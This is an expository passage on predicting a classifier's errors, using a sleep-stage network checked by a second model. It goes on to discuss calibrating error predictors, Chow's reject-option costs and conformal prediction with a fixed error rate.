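Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *COVER*, measured how much another model contributes to predicting a classifier's errors. Their base classifier is a neural network that assigns each 30-second stretch of a brain-wave recording to one of five sleep stages. The other model is a random forest that uses hand-designed features of the same recording. The error predictor is a logistic regression that takes 37 numbers summarising the two models' probabilities and how far they disagree, and it never changes the network's answer.

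The table compares ways of choosing which answers to accept. Each method accepted the same 20,639 answers' worth of recordings in total, with the same number for each person:

| Basis for accepting answers | Errors accepted |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the two models | 2,284 |
| The network's confidence | 1,467 |
| Best error predictor using only the network's probabilities | 1,198 |
| Weighted combination of the two models' outputs | 1,031 |
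| Error predictor using both models' probabilities | 867 |

The best method accepted 600 fewer errors than using the network's confidence did. An error predictor could avoid 269 of these by using all of the network's probabilities instead of just the largest, so the network's confidence was wrong in a detectable way. Avoiding the other 331 required the second model.

Disagreement alone was much worse than confidence at predicting errors because either model may be the one that is wrong. The error predictor can use each model's confidence when they disagree. The data come from only 20 people, though the researchers always tested the predictor on people whose data it had not been trained on. Because the network's answers stayed fixed, these figures don't show whether the second model would have been more useful for improving those answers.

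### When the error predictor is wrong

An error predictor also makes mistakes, which raises the question of what should check it. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should monitor themselves and decide where to use computation. But they note that when one model triggers the correction of another, the trigger can fail, as human self-monitoring does.

They suggest measuring two aspects of such failures, sensitivity and bias, which they take from psychology. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC measures it. Bias usually means a general tendency towards too much or too little confidence, which is a form of miscalibration. They also call for calibrated error predictors, and cite the forest drone and the system for finding missed cars as second models that need calibration. Calibration would make it easier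 to choose a threshold with Chow's rule but, as with classifiers, wouldn't improve the ranking.

Chuprov and colleagues also cite the proofs by Shakarian and colleagues about the limits of relabelling. Paulo Shakarian co-wrote both papers. The proofs mostly concern what a system can do after a correct warning, so they do little to address the worry about false warnings.

Chow's costs give a more direct answer, because a warning doesn't have to be reliable to be worth acting on. If a share *q* of flagged answers is wrong, giving a flagged answer costs *q* on average and withholding it costs *c*, so withholding is better whenever *q* exceeds *c*. In the running example with *c* = 0.2, the 150 flagged answers would cost 120 if given and 30 if withheld. Withholding would still cost less even if 70% of the flags were false alarms. The designer doesn't need a third model to check the second, but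 does need labelled examples to estimate *q*, and that estimate can stop holding when the data change, as the robot-arm probes' false-alarm rate did on new tasks.

Another approach is to fix the error rate in advance. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes instead of one answer. The true class falls outside the set at a rate the designer chooses, such as 5%, and the system can refuse to answer when the set contains more than one class. That rate is an average over all inputs, so if the system answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong. The guarantee also requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and a change in the data after deployment breaks that condition.
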